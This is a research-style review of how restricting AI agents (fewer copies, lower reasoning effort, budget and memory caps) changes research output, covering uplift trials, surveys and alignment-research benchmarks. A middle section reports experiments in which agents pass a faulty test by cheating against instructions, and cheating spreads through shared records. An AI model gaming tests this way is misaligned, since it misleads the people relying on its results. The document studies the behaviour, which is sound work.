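The formula comes from economic models of research, in which additional researchers increasingly duplicate each other's work. Forecasters who apply it to AI have mostly chosen the exponent by judgement. One informal estimate is 0.5, and survey answers behind the *AI 2027* forecast imply about 0.3. These estimates may not be of the same quantity. If research also depends on computing power for experiments, and labour enters the formula with its own exponent of 0.5, then a penalty of 0.5 for working in parallel gives copies an overall exponent of 0.25. The 0.25 figure applies when the developer cuts copies but leaves the experiments' computing power alone, and cutting both would reduce research further.

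No published experiment appears to estimate the exponent by running research agents in teams of many different sizes. *ResearchGym* gives a crude estimate of 0.6, since three attempts gave 1.94 times the score of a single attempt. But this estimate is based on only five problems and a score that can't rise far above 1, so it is almost no help in predicting the difference between 25 copies and 100.

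The exponent should also vary with the type of work. A hundred copies can label a hundred batches of transcripts almost a hundred times as fast as one copy can, but they can't do much to speed up a project in which each experiment depends on the previous one.

Duplicated ideas are a particular problem for copies of one model. Garikaparthi and colleagues looked at more than 20 runs on the problem of teaching a model new tasks without making it forget old ones. The methods had different names, but all combined the same two standard techniques. A hundred such copies might mostly test small variations of one idea. Using several models, or assigning each copy a different approach, could help.

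### Teams that share findings

Sharing results lets agents avoid each other's failures and build on each other's successes. There were signs of this benefit in the forum experiment by Chen, Wen and Kirchner, but only in single runs. Dahal and colleagues' controller passed earlier results to later workers much more often than the comparison agent. The controller produced about twice as many pieces of work on olympiad proofs with Gemini 3.1 Pro, and roughly ten times as many links between them.

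However, coordination uses part of the budget. On a program-reconstruction benchmark with Opus 4.8, the controller scored 56.6% with 400 model calls, while the simpler agent scored 62.7%. With 1,200 calls, the controller scored 67.2% and the simpler agent 65.3%. A large team on a tight budget may therefore get less done than a simpler arrangement.

Teams can also spread bad work. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, ran 17 experiments with about 20,000 agents. Each agent had to write a program, but one of the tests was faulty, and agents could pass it only by cheating in a way the instructions forbade. An honest agent could submit correct code that failed the test, or report the fault.

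Among agents working alone, 7% cheated. When a shared record included a teammate's cheat that the system had accepted, 94% cheated, compared with 4% when the record held only honest work. An AI reviewer rejected 171 of 172 cheats, but 34% of the agents who then saw them in the record still cheated. This may be partly because the rejected cheats were still examples of code that passed the faulty test.

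Vaid also connected agents in networks of 256, where each agent saw the work of six neighbours, and planted one cheater in each network. Three rounds after the cheat first appeared, 30% of agents were cheating, compared with 12% when honest agents posted warnings. Warnings worked much less well once the system had accepted a cheat. In a separate team experiment where this had happened, 82% of agents cheated despite a warning.

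How often agents cheat depends heavily on the model. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated in 84 cases where it could see an accepted cheat, and it reported the faulty test every time. Vaid planted the first cheat in most of the experiments and used only programming problems with one faulty test, so the rates could be very different in real research. Still, a developer who counts accepted results could mistake the spread of cheats for a benefit of teamwork, and so overestimate how much research is lost by shrinking the team.

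Limiting memory can help keep cheating on one task from carrying over to the next. Within one conversation, 70% of agents that had seen an accepted cheat cheated again on a new problem, compared with 32% of those whose first record had been empty. When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's written notes, the rates were 39% and 32%. Replacing agents between tasks while keeping their notes may therefore remove much of the influence of earlier cheating without discarding everything the agents have learned.

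## Studies of human researchers working with AI

The experiments described so far mostly tested agents working alone. In a research group, people also choose the questions, correct the agent and decide which results to trust. A restriction can therefore reduce the group's output by more or less than it reduces the agent's. Several studies have compared people using different models, or people working with and without AI, but none of them directly measures the loss from restricting a single model.

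### What agent benchmarks leave out

A researcher working with an AI agent can make up for much of what a restriction removes. The researcher can tell an agent without lasting memory what failed yesterday, or fetch a paper for one that can't browse the web. An agent working alone on a benchmark gets no such help, so a restriction may reduce its score more than it would reduce a team's output.

Benchmark scores can miss the time people spend checking and fixing an AI's work. METR's *Notes* include a March 2026 study of code changes that AI agents wrote for SWE-bench Verified. About half of the changes that passed the automatic tests were not good enough for the projects' maintainers to accept. The benchmark counts these changes as successes, but in a real project someone has to find and fix their faults. A restriction that makes an agent slightly more careless could add many hours of this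 work without changing the agent's benchmark score.

In an invented example, a researcher spends 10 hours on an experiment, 6 working and 4 waiting for an AI agent. A restriction doubles the time the agent takes. The agent's output per hour falls by 50%, but the experiment now takes 14 hours, so the pair's output falls by only 29%. If the restricted agent also makes mistakes that take the researcher 3 hours to find, the experiment takes 17 hours and the pair's loss is 41%. With more than 6 extra hours of checking, the pair would lose more than the agent alone. A researcher with plenty of other work to do while waiting, however, might lose almost nothing from the slower agent.

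Ordinary office research still requires people, even with the best models. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tested six models on tasks from the research group Epoch AI. None met Epoch AI's standard for an employee, including the two that lead its index of AI capabilities.

### A trial on one fixed task

Uplift is the factor by which AI increases a person's or an organisation's research output compared with doing the same work without AI. The most direct way to measure it is to give people different AI tools and time them on the same job.

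In METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), Michal Bravansky and Khalid Mahamud piloted a version of this that compares two models. They randomly assigned each participant either Anthropic's Fable 5 or its older Opus 4.6. Participants then each had eight hours of active working time to minimize the running time of the same fine-tuning script, a program that further trains an existing model.

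The participants with Fable 5 took about 4.4 hours to reach the result that the Opus 4.6 group reached after eight. If $P_F(t)$ and $P_O(t)$ are the two groups' results after $t$ hours, the calculation is

$$P_F(t^*) = P_O(8), \qquad \text{speed-up} = \frac{8}{t^*} = \frac{8}{4.4} \approx 1.8$$

A person who had to switch from Fable 5 to Opus 4.6 would therefore lose about 45% of their output on this task, measured in hours of human work (1 − 4.4/8). This calculation uses the same idea as TasteVal's compute multiplier, with a person's time in place of GPU time.

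Because the task is fixed, nobody can choose a job that suits the tool, and everyone's result is on the same scale. With random assignment, only chance can put the better engineers in one group, though this can easily happen in a small study.

The 1.8 is a rough figure for one task, from a pilot that METR published as a research note. METR's research notes get less review than its main papers. The figure also depends on the point of comparison, since Fable 5's lead might have been larger or smaller against the other group's result after four hours. Active human time also leaves out model fees and chip time.

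### Testing a restriction the same way

The same design would measure the effect of a restriction if both groups used the same model and only one group was restricted. For example, to measure how low reasoning effort affects its researchers' work, a developer could give half the participants the model at maximum effort and half the model at low effort, with the same tools and instructions. The developer would track each person's best result over eight active hours, then find the time $t^*$ at which the unrestricted group reached the restricted group's final result. The productivity loss is $1 - t^*/8$.

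Several details matter more here than in a comparison of two models:

- The developer should enforce the limit in software, because a participant under time pressure may ignore an instruction, as some agents do.
- Participants should have no other AI to fall back on. Someone who opens a second assistant in another window has removed the restriction.
- Both groups need practice first. People who have just lost web access may not yet have learnt which papers to fetch in advance, and the result would describe their first day under the restriction instead of their tenth week.
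- If possible, participants shouldn't know which version they have. This is feasible for reasoning effort, though slower replies might give it away. It is hardly feasible for a missing tool.

Two more groups of runs in which the agent works alone, one restricted and one not, would show how much researchers compensate for the restriction. If the restriction reduced output by 50% when the agent worked alone but by 20% when it worked with a researcher, agent benchmarks would considerably overstate the team's loss.

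The main obstacle is the number of people. Participants can't do the same task twice, because the second time they already know the solution, so differences in skill between the groups add noise. If $r$ is the ratio of the two groups' typical times and $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the logarithm of a person's time, the number of people each group needs is roughly

$$n \approx \frac{2\,(1.96+0.84)^2\,\sigma^2}{(\ln r)^2}$$

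This gives an 80% chance of detecting a real difference at the usual 5% significance level. The table assumes $\sigma = 0.5$, which means about two-thirds of people take between 0.6 and 1.65 times the typical time. It also assumes each person works eight hours at $150 an hour.

| True loss | Ratio of times | People per group | Total pay |
|---|---|---|---|
| 45% | 1.82 | 11 | $26,000 |
| 20% | 1.25 | 79 | $190,000 |
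| 10% | 1.11 | 354 | $850,000 |

The spread in people's times is a guess, and a wider spread would raise every number. But a study of this kind can detect a large loss inexpensively, though it would hardly ever detect a small one. A developer could save money by giving each person two similar tasks, one with the restriction and one without, in random order. If the tasks were about equally hard, differences in skill would largely cancel out.

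*We Need to Get Serious About Uplift Studies*, a post on the forum LessWrong, proposes many short tasks instead of one long one. Fifty tasks, each taking a person with an AI about an hour, would cost around $10,000 for every new model. Experts in a valuable field such as AI research might cost ten times as much. The post recommends two or three engineers per task, with new engineers for each model so that nobody has seen the tasks before. Short tasks would cover more kinds of work, but they would probably miss most of the damage from a memory limit, because an hour's work rarely exceeds a context window.

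### Developers who would not work without AI

METR switched to fixed tasks after its earlier design stopped working. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) reports a study that used the earlier design. It covered 16 programmers working on 246 tasks in software projects they knew well, with an average of five years' experience on each project. The programmers listed their tasks in advance, and a random draw decided whether they could use AI on each one. Between February and June 2025, tasks took 19% longer with AI, with an interval from 2% to 39%.

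That result is for AI tools that are long out of date, and it was never very precise. *Modelling Variation in the METR Uplift Study* reanalyses the trial, assuming that the effect of AI varies between settings as much as effects do in medicine and economics. Under that assumption, repeating the trial elsewhere with the same AI could have found anything from a 55% decrease in the time taken to a 193% increase.

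METR (2026) started a second trial in August 2025, with ten of the original programmers and 47 new ones, and collected data on more than 800 tasks. The returning programmers took an estimated 18% less time with AI (interval: 38% less to 9% more). The new programmers took an estimated 4% less time (interval: 15% less to 9% more). METR does not trust either estimate and thinks both probably understate the benefit.

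Many developers no longer wanted to do half their work without AI. Some refused to take part, probably those who expected the most from AI. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which gave developers less reason to take part. Of those who did, 30% to 50% said they had left some tasks out of the study because they did not want to do them without AI. One avoided issues that would take two hours with AI but 20 without it. Another completed none of the tasks randomly assigned to be done without AI.

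An invented example shows how much this can distort an average. A programmer has ten tasks. Seven take 4 hours each by hand and 3.6 with AI, and three take 20 hours each by hand and 2 with AI. AI cuts the total from 88 hours to about 31, a saving of 65%. If the programmer keeps the three long tasks out of the trial, the measured saving is only 10%.

The trial had other problems too. Some developers said they took on different kinds of tasks when they had AI. Some said the quality of their finished work differed between the two conditions, for example in how many tests or how much documentation they wrote. Others ran several agents at once and did unrelated work while they waited, so they could not say how long a task had taken.

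METR listed several alternatives, including shorter and better-paid experiments, fixed tasks, and assigning each developer to use AI for all tasks or none. Under the last design, developers would have no reason to hold back individual tasks, but those who like AI would have an even stronger reason to refuse to take part, and the study would need more participants.

In a restriction study, both groups have an AI, so nobody faces 20 hours of work by hand and fewer people have a reason to stay away. Selection can still bias the result if the limit is harsh. For example, programmers who chose their own tasks might hold back the ones that most need web access, and the trial would then underestimate the loss from removing it. A fixed task prevents this, but people can still give up. If the restricted group gives up more often and the experimenter averages only the finished work, the trial will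 also underestimate the loss. Scoring everyone's best result at eight hours, including those who stopped early, removes most of this bias.

### When Fable 5 disappeared

Selection is also less of a problem when an outside event takes a tool away from everyone. On 12 June 2026, a US export-control order suspended access to Fable 5 for all customers until 1 July. The strongest model they could still use was Opus 4.8, which scores 10.8 points lower on SWE-Bench Pro.

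In *Higher-Scoring Coding Models Did Not Get More Work Done* (2026), Yining Hua of Harvard used the suspension to estimate what access to Fable 5 was worth to programmers. The outcome was the merge rate, the share of proposed code changes that a project accepts. Hua compared Fable 5 users with developers who had never used it, by a method called difference-in-differences:

$$\text{effect} = \big(\text{change in Fable 5 users' merge rate}\big) - \big(\text{change in the others' merge rate}\big)$$

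If the first group's rate fell from 80% to 78% while the second group's fell from 75% to 74%, the estimated effect would be a drop of 1 percentage point. The method assumes that without the suspension both groups would have changed by the same amount. It removes the effect of anything that changed both groups equally that month, such as holidays.

The suspension barely changed merge rates. Upgrading to newer models during 2026 did not reliably increase merged work. Starting to use a coding agent made a much larger difference. The evidence on upgrades is weaker because developers chose when to switch.

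This result and METR's pilot, in which the better model saved almost half the working time, can both be true because the studies measured different things. If a programmer takes twice as long over each change but the same share is accepted, the merge rate stays the same while output halves. Developers may also have saved their hardest work for July. Opus 4.8 is also newer than the Opus 4.6 in METR's pilot, so losing Fable 5 made less difference to its users.

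The study is mainly useful as a template for developers considering a restriction. A company that limits its own models on a known date could make the same comparison between affected and unaffected teams, provided it counts finished work and hours as well as acceptance rates.

### What staff think they gain

Surveys are much cheaper than trials, and Anthropic has used several to judge how much its models speed up its own research. The surveys for the system cards (the documents a company publishes with a new model) of Opus 4.5 and 4.6 had fewer than 20 respondents each. For its later Mythos model, Anthropic polled 130 people on Slack.

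Users' estimates of how much AI speeds up their work vary widely. *wunan's Shortform* relays a summary of an Anthropic system card in which heavy users reported a median gain of 2 times and a mean above 3, which the summary's writer suspects is inflated. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that by October 2026, staff said in Slack polls that the company's best internal model made them about 12 times faster at their own work. They voted with emoji, and METR treated the result as very loose evidence.

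METR had already criticised one of these surveys when it reviewed Anthropic's February 2026 Risk Report. Anthropic used the survey to help argue that Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research. METR thought the survey provided little evidence on that question because the sample was too small, the answer options were too coarse, and the framing could have influenced the replies. It recommended changing all three. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a "no". METR agreed that the risk was very low, but based that conclusion on other evidence, including its own tests.

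People are poor judges of what they would have done without AI, and a bigger survey doesn't fix that. In METR's 2025 trial, programmers overestimated the time AI saved them by about 40 percentage points on average. Many of them would have said that AI sped them up when it had measurably slowed them down.

METR surveyed 349 technical workers from February to April 2026. Most surveys ask about speed, meaning how long the same tasks would have taken without AI. To get a better measure, METR also asked about value, for instance how many months it would have taken to deliver equally valuable work without AI. The median estimate was that AI multiplied speed by 3 and value by 1.4 to 2, depending on how the value question was worded.

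The gain in speed and the gain in value can differ because AI changes which tasks people do. Suppose a researcher using AI spends 25 hours of a 40-hour week on an analysis that would have taken 60 hours without AI, and the other 15 hours on a data dashboard that would also have taken 60. The researcher has done 120 hours' worth of tasks in 40 hours, so the speed gain is 3 times. If the dashboard is useless, equally valuable work would have taken only 60 hours without AI, so the gain in value is 1.5 times.

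The choice of question matters just as much when measuring a restriction. Taken at face value, the speed answers imply that losing all AI access would cut output by 67%, while the value answers imply a cut of 29% to 50%. A survey about a restricted model should therefore ask how long respondents would take to produce equally valuable work with that model, because otherwise they will count the loss of work they never needed, such as some dashboards.

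Even the value figures are probably too high. METR examined seven people who reported gains of at least tenfold on two or more value questions. It could see the public output of two of them, and was confident that both had overstated their gains. METR's own staff gave the lowest estimates of any group, perhaps because they knew about the earlier overestimates. Only about 2% of the people METR emailed replied, and they may well be more enthusiastic about AI than most.

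METR also asked how much pay people would give up to keep their AI tools for a month. The median answer was 29% of salary, but answers varied widely, and some people offered more than they earned. METR suggests an improved version in which researchers actually take away some respondents' AI for a month, with a known probability. This would turn a question about preferences into a small experiment, which could also test a restriction instead of a complete ban.

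### Anthropic's pace as a whole

The largest study of AI's effect on research, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), covered a whole company. METR staff spent eleven weeks examining the company's internal data and interviewed about 15 employees. They saw test scores for unreleased models, figures on training compute and records of how employees used AI, but they didn't ask to use the unreleased models.

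According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), most of the METR team concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR would not be surprised if the true multiple were nearer 1.3 or 3. The conclusion covers only well-specified tasks, where someone can say clearly what counts as success.

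The main public evidence is an index that combines many benchmarks into one score. Since October 2025, the scores of Anthropic's models have risen at 1.9 times the earlier rate (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8). Other reasonable analyses give 1.1 to 2.9. Including other developers' models gives 1.4, perhaps because Anthropic's earlier scores understated its progress, or because its models are less tuned to benchmarks. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, notes that adding the latest of the unreleased models raised the estimate from about 1.7 to 1.9 and made a lasting change of pace look more likely than a single jump.

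METR's best guess is that AI caused about 80% of the acceleration, though it is quite unsure of this. It ruled out faster growth in training compute as the cause. Other factors probably played a large part in late 2025, and one researcher thought hiring was the biggest. METR also found no obvious bottleneck that would stop the pace from rising further over the next year (Lorica, 2026, *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*).

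These figures give a rough estimate of the loss. If the pace has doubled and AI accounts for 80% of the increase, the pace without that extra help would be 1.2 times the old one, or 40% below the present pace.

| Current pace, compared with the old one | Pace without the extra help from AI | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| 1.3 times | 1.06 times | 18% |
| 2 times | 1.2 times | 40% |
| 3 times | 1.4 times | 53% |

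Researchers at Anthropic were already using AI before October 2025, so this is not the loss from giving it up completely. It also assumes that the effects of the causes simply add together.

Outsiders can't check most of the reasoning, because Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Anthropic had the right to redact anything that was not public, and it said it wanted to protect information that "could accelerate other AI developers". The redacted material includes estimates of algorithmic progress and details of bottlenecks, which would have helped show which parts of the research depend most on AI.

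An earlier episode shows how much the wording of a summary can matter when the evidence is private. Anthropic said publicly in August 2026 that AI had not yet doubled the speed of its research. According to Brinsa, the central estimate in the private version of that report was a speedup just below 2, and Anthropic considered a higher figure plausible. METR calculated that one of the report's leading indicators implied a speedup of 1.97. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk was low, but thought Anthropic might already have crossed its own early-warning threshold.

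### Why a trend can't isolate one restriction

The staff polls and the assessment may both be right, even though employees felt 12 times faster while the company moved twice as fast. A researcher who can set up an experiment in an afternoon may still have to wait days for the training run, and ten quick experiments may produce nothing worth keeping. One researcher told METR that people used to skip ideas that took a day or two to implement, and now try many more of them. These extra ideas are presumably less promising on average than the ones people would have tried anyway.

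The two figures would be consistent if AI made about 55% of the work of producing a better model 12 times faster and left the rest unchanged. In that case, a restriction that halved that speedup, from 12 times to 6, would slow the company by only about 8%. This simple illustration relies on a very loose poll, but it shows that staff could feel a restriction strongly even if it slowed the company only a little. Kwa has to account for the same gap between the effect on staff and the effect on the company in *Because 8 ≈ e², Anthropic's researcher uplift is plausibly >2x* (2026), which tries to estimate research output from the amount of code that staff produce.

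An 8% effect would be undetectable in METR's data, where the pace could be anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times the old one. There is also no unrestricted copy of Anthropic to compare with. Over any period long enough to show a trend, the company also releases new models, hires people and buys chips. If it imposed a token cap in the same month that a better model arrived, the pace might rise, and the cap would appear not to have slowed research.

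A company-wide index could also miss the restriction because it tracks how capable the models are. Limiting the agents that do safety research might halve the safety teams' output and leave the index unchanged. METR had planned to check how Anthropic divided its computing power between capabilities and safety, but Anthropic dropped that part of the work before METR reached a conclusion.

A company can get a usable estimate by restricting a randomly chosen half of its teams for a month or two and comparing the change in their output with the change in the other teams' output. New models and new chips would affect both halves equally. The estimate would be too low if people on restricted teams asked colleagues on unrestricted teams to run things for them. The company would also need enough teams for chance differences to even out.

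## How far the results apply to alignment research

A company that restricts the AI's compute and tools for half of its safety teams still needs a way to measure how much research each half produced. Most of the losses reported so far were measured on tasks that are scored automatically. Some alignment research can be scored this way, and agents do it well, but so far they have done badly at much of the alignment research that can't.

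### Counting alignment research

Alignment researchers develop training methods that make models behave better and evaluations that detect when models behave badly. They also report interpretability findings, which are claims about what happens inside a model, and write conceptual arguments about questions that no current experiment can settle, such as whether a safety plan would still work on a much smarter system. Each kind of output needs its own unit. The table lists the outputs roughly from easiest to hardest to check.

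| Output | What to count | How to check it |
|---|---|---|
| Training method | Improvement on tests the agent never saw | Run the tests |
| Interpretability finding | Findings that a second team replicates | Repeat the analysis, then alter the model and see if it changes as predicted |
| Evaluation | Evaluations that other researchers adopt | Try it on models with known faults, then ask experts if it measures something they care about |
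| Conceptual argument | Expert ratings on a fixed scale | Have several experts read it |

An experimenter should record reviewers' hours next to each count, because a finding that takes a week to check uses a week the team could have spent on something else.

Counting papers would be a misleading way to measure lost research, because an agent can write a paper with almost no effort. In *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026), another version of the work on small models' bad habits described earlier, agents wrote a short paper for each of 1,601 methods, but only the best few methods for each habit mattered in the end. If a restriction halved the number of papers but left the best methods unchanged, the count would show a 50% loss even though no useful research had been lost.

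Counting only papers that pass peer review doesn't fix this. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) cites two years in which NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, sent the same submissions to two separate committees. About half of the accepted papers would have been rejected on a second review. A developer can also submit many generated papers and report only those accepted.

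Lines of code are also a poor measure of research progress. In the weak-to-strong experiment by Wen and colleagues, the agents' programs grew longer at first as their scores rose, but later the scores kept rising while the length barely changed. Chen and colleagues found that methods became more complex over a run, but among methods from the same stage of a run, the link between complexity and score weakened or even reversed.

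Counting accepted results is safer if the people who accept them will have to rely on them. The METR study of rejected software changes showed that automatic tests are no substitute for those people's judgment.

### Research with an automatic score

Wen and colleagues' nine agents did a whole alignment project themselves, from choosing ideas to analysing results, and scored 0.97 to the human researchers' 0.23. Their best method also worked on mathematics and coding data that the agents had not used to develop it. A second method worked on mathematics but failed on code.

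Wen and colleagues also gave each agent a different, loosely worded research direction in one set of runs. These agents improved faster and finished higher than nine agents that chose their own directions and soon converged on a few similar ideas. A developer who can run only a few copies could probably recover some of the loss by giving each one a different direction.

Too much direction made the agents' results worse. When they had to follow a fixed sequence of steps, they could no longer run a quick test of an idea before committing to a full training run. Results were much worse still when Claude wrote a long list of specific ideas in advance. Sharing findings worked best when every agent had a local copy of them all, and less well when agents had to query a remote store. These three results come from development runs and have no figures, so they can't be used to estimate a productivity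 loss. They still matter to anyone planning a restriction, because prescribed steps and a monitored channel between agents are natural ways to make agents easier to supervise.

Chen and colleagues studied a broader set of ten kinds of misbehaviour. The agents' best methods closed between 26% and 96% of the gap to a perfect score. The lowest figure was for sycophancy and the highest for reward hacking, where a model exploits a flawed measure of success. For all ten, the best method also beat the untrained model on a benchmark the agents had never seen.

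For a human baseline, the researchers collected 30 ideas from 28 people with an average of 2.5 years in AI safety. The ideas covered seven of the ten problems. The agents passed the best human idea on all seven, after 6.4 hours on average. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison was uneven. The people had up to eight hours to develop an idea and could not revise it after seeing a result, while the agents' figure is the best of roughly 150 scored attempts. The result is better evidence that agents can try many ideas than that any one of their ideas is better. Starting the agents from a human idea did not affect their performance.

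Their ablations are the closest thing to a restriction experiment on alignment research. Removing the shared forum caused a loss of about 27%. Removing the prepared literature review cut the share of the gap closed from 29.4% to 20.7%, a loss of 30%. Both figures come from single runs on sycophancy.

Chen and colleagues also gave an agent a more realistic task under a real restriction. They had Claude Sonnet 5 improve an early version of the stronger Opus 4.8, and allowed the agent to create training data but not to invent new training methods. After about 60 hours and more than 50 attempts, its best version closed 65% of the gap on a behavioural audit. The released Opus 4.8, after Anthropic's full alignment training, closed 72%. There was no unrestricted agent to compare with, so the seven-point difference doesn't show how much the restriction held the agent back. The audit also covers only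 the ten problems the agent was working on, though the agent made substantial progress on them with only one of its usual tools.

For work like this, the losses measured on ordinary machine-learning tasks are a reasonable guide, because both kinds of work involve proposing a change, training a model and reading the score. If low reasoning effort reduced these agents' speed by 55%, as it did for Opus 5.0 in TasteVal, they would pass the best human idea after about 14 hours instead of 6.4. That is a large loss in percentage terms, but the agents would still need less than a day.

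The guide fails when the score doesn't measure research. On Wen and colleagues' mathematics data, agents found that the most common answer to a problem was usually right. On the coding data, they ran the programs to see which worked. Preventing either trick, like preventing cheating, would lose no research. Some model failures also have no benchmark, because they are new or were too minor in weaker models for anyone to build one. Wen and colleagues expect the bottleneck to move from having ideas to designing evaluations.

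### Research that people have to judge

Agents do not yet seem to be good at designing evaluations. METR tested this in November 2026 as part of a wider study, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026), which relays a report from MIT Technology Review, describes a task in which models designed new AI evaluations for METR's researchers to score. The researchers considered none of them useful. In another task, models rated philosophical arguments and did worse than people.

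The press account's emphasis on the shortfall and the rapid improvement described in METR's own title can both be right. The title also says that the relevant abilities "are getting harder to measure". The strength of the evidence from "not a single one" also depends on the number of attempts, since no successes in ten tries would be compatible with a true success rate as high as 26%.

Earlier in the year, METR (2026) found a similar split among agents used inside AI companies. When progress was easy to verify, agents completed software projects that would take experts days or weeks. They were much weaker at strategic judgment and at modelling an adversary, which are both needed to design an evaluation meant to catch a deceptive model.

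Kirgis and colleagues tested agents on entire research projects. They took the central questions of two papers that researchers had submitted to NeurIPS but not yet made public, and gave each question to an agent running Claude Opus 4.8. Those researchers then graded the agent's work on their question as they would a conference submission. One question, from the UK AI Security Institute, bears directly on safety. It was whether a model's personality can be split into separate traits, and whether people can control each trait by editing the model's weights. The other was how to build an alarm that goes off when a model for tabular data has become less accurate. Each agent had six days, GPUs, full web access and $3,000 for model fees.

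The authors rejected both of the agents' papers, scoring them 2 and 1 out of 6. The agents could handle the engineering. They ran hundreds of experiments and repaired crashed machines on their own, and their first ideas resembled the authors' early ones. But they gave up their most ambitious ideas after small, weak tests. The agent working on personality had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on one approach after five. The other agent tried a few signals from inside the model and, when they failed, concluded that no such signal could work. Viet Nguyen, who reviewed that paper, called this "a huge leap". When AI reviewers kept rejecting their drafts, the agents added caveats and narrowed their claims.

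Two questions are a very small sample. The reviewers knew that an AI had written the papers, and they had already answered the same questions in their own way. Some of the team are also known to doubt that AI will soon improve itself without limit, a bias that Kirgis and colleagues disclose. But the papers had plain faults, such as hand-picked data and conclusions that didn't follow. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, running in OpenAI's own scaffold, failed in nearly all the same ways on the tabular question. The result may not hold for newer models.

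Here too, how much research the agents produced depends on the unit of measurement. They produced no accepted papers but a few findings. One author was interested to learn that training a model on only the style of misaligned answers did not make it misbehave more broadly.

Experiments don't test conceptual arguments, so someone has to rate them. In *Introducing the Conceptual Reasoning Index*, Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues (2026) collected 1,461 arguments against positions in decision theory, philosophy and AI risk, and had experts rate each one using a detailed rubric. According to Epoch AI, a model taking the test, called LMCA, rates the same arguments, and its score is the correlation between its ratings and the experts'. METR (2026) used LMCA as one of five tasks when it tested Opus 5.5 before release.

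The index combines LMCA with two smaller tests, one of logical consistency and one of decision theory. Scores have risen steadily since late 2024, and Opus 5 scored 73.6 out of 100 in August 2026. Cooper and colleagues put the practical ceiling at about 91 because experts disagree. They loosely expect models to approach the ceiling on LMCA within about a year.

Rating an argument is easier than thinking of a good one, so the index probably overstates how good models are at conceptual research. LMCA can also test how well models come up with arguments. One model writes a new argument against a position, and a second model rates it after seeing how experts rated the existing arguments on that position. Cooper and colleagues report that these ratings are fairly accurate, but the index doesn't include them yet.

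### What a cap would take away

A restriction can't remove research that the agent wasn't producing. If neither the unrestricted agent nor the restricted one gets any papers accepted, the productivity cost is 1 − 0/0, which is undefined, and nothing is lost in practice. Kirgis and colleagues' two main runs fit this view well. Both ended with more than half of the money for model fees unspent, so a cap of $1,500 would not have stopped either agent from doing anything it did. The researchers doubt that more time or resources would have changed the outcome much.

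The opposite can happen once an agent is good enough to succeed sometimes. A long project depends on many decisions, and one bad decision can ruin it. If the agent gets each of $n$ decisions right with probability $p$ when unrestricted and $p'$ when restricted, and nobody corrects its mistakes, then

$$\text{productivity cost} = 1-\left(\frac{p'}{p}\right)^{n}$$

Suppose that less reasoning lowers the chance of a good decision from 95% to 90%:

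| Decisions in the project | Success, unrestricted | Success, restricted | Productivity cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 95% | 90% | 5% |
| 5 | 77% | 59% | 24% |
| 20 | 36% | 12% | 66% |
| 50 | 8% | 0.5% | 93% |

The numbers are invented, and real mistakes are neither independent nor always fatal, but they show how the same cap could have little effect on a short task and ruin a long one. In the same example, if a researcher checks the 20-decision project after every five decisions and sends back any stage that went wrong, the agent's loss falls from 66% to 24%, though checking takes the researcher's time.

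Kirgis and colleagues provide one small piece of evidence that reasoning matters for open-ended work. Before their main runs, they tried both questions with Opus 4.8's reasoning switched off. Those agents skimmed the literature, wrote much worse papers and stopped within a few days. The researchers didn't think the papers were worth sending to the original authors. Reasoning therefore improved the work, but not enough to change the verdict.

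Money limits could also restrict other models more. GPT-5.6 Sol spent all $3,000 of its budget in just over two days. Most of it went to trying out hypotheses, which left only a few hundred dollars for writing the paper. With half the budget, it would have run out of money before it began testing its chosen method at any scale.

The evidence supports a different expectation for each kind of work:

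| Work | What unrestricted agents can do | Likely loss from a cap on reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Training methods with a benchmark | Beat experts' untested ideas | Moderate, and close to the losses on other machine-learning tasks |
| Interpretability findings | Run the experiments and turn up minor results | Moderate for the experiments, small for choosing what to study |
| New evaluations | Nothing that METR's staff found useful | Small for now |
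| Conceptual arguments | Rate arguments fairly well, but below expert level | Unknown |

The first row has the best support. The interpretability row is mostly a guess, because the closest thing to an end-to-end test is the personality question, which is a single project. A developer could easily collect the missing evidence on conceptual arguments. Cooper and colleagues ran every model at maximum effort, so their scores don't show how much worse the models would do with less thinking, but the expert ratings already exist and anyone with access could rerun the test at a lower effort setting.

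The research lost to restrictions may not stay small for long. An agent that never produces a useful evaluation has nothing to lose, but once it sometimes produces one, restrictions could eliminate most of that useful work, as in the lower rows of the decision example.

### Time spent checking

People have to read what agents produce, and their time can limit a team more than the agents' speed does. Suppose agents write $N$ drafts a week, reviewers have $H$ hours, each draft takes $c$ hours to check, and a share $q$ of the drafts is sound. If the reviewers catch every mistake, then

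$$\text{sound results per week} = q \times \min\!\left(N,\ \frac{H}{c}\right)$$

Suppose copies of an AI write 30 drafts, half of them sound, and a team has 40 hours to review them at four hours per draft. The team reviews ten drafts and keeps five. Cutting the number of copies by two-thirds leaves ten drafts, and the team still keeps five, so the restriction doesn't reduce its output. If the developer instead keeps all the copies but limits their reasoning, they might still write 30 drafts, but with only 30% sound and the muddled ones raising the average checking time to five hours. The team would then review eight drafts and keep 2.4, a loss of 52%.

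A team short of reviewers should prefer to limit the number of copies of the AI, while a team that can check results automatically has less reason to.

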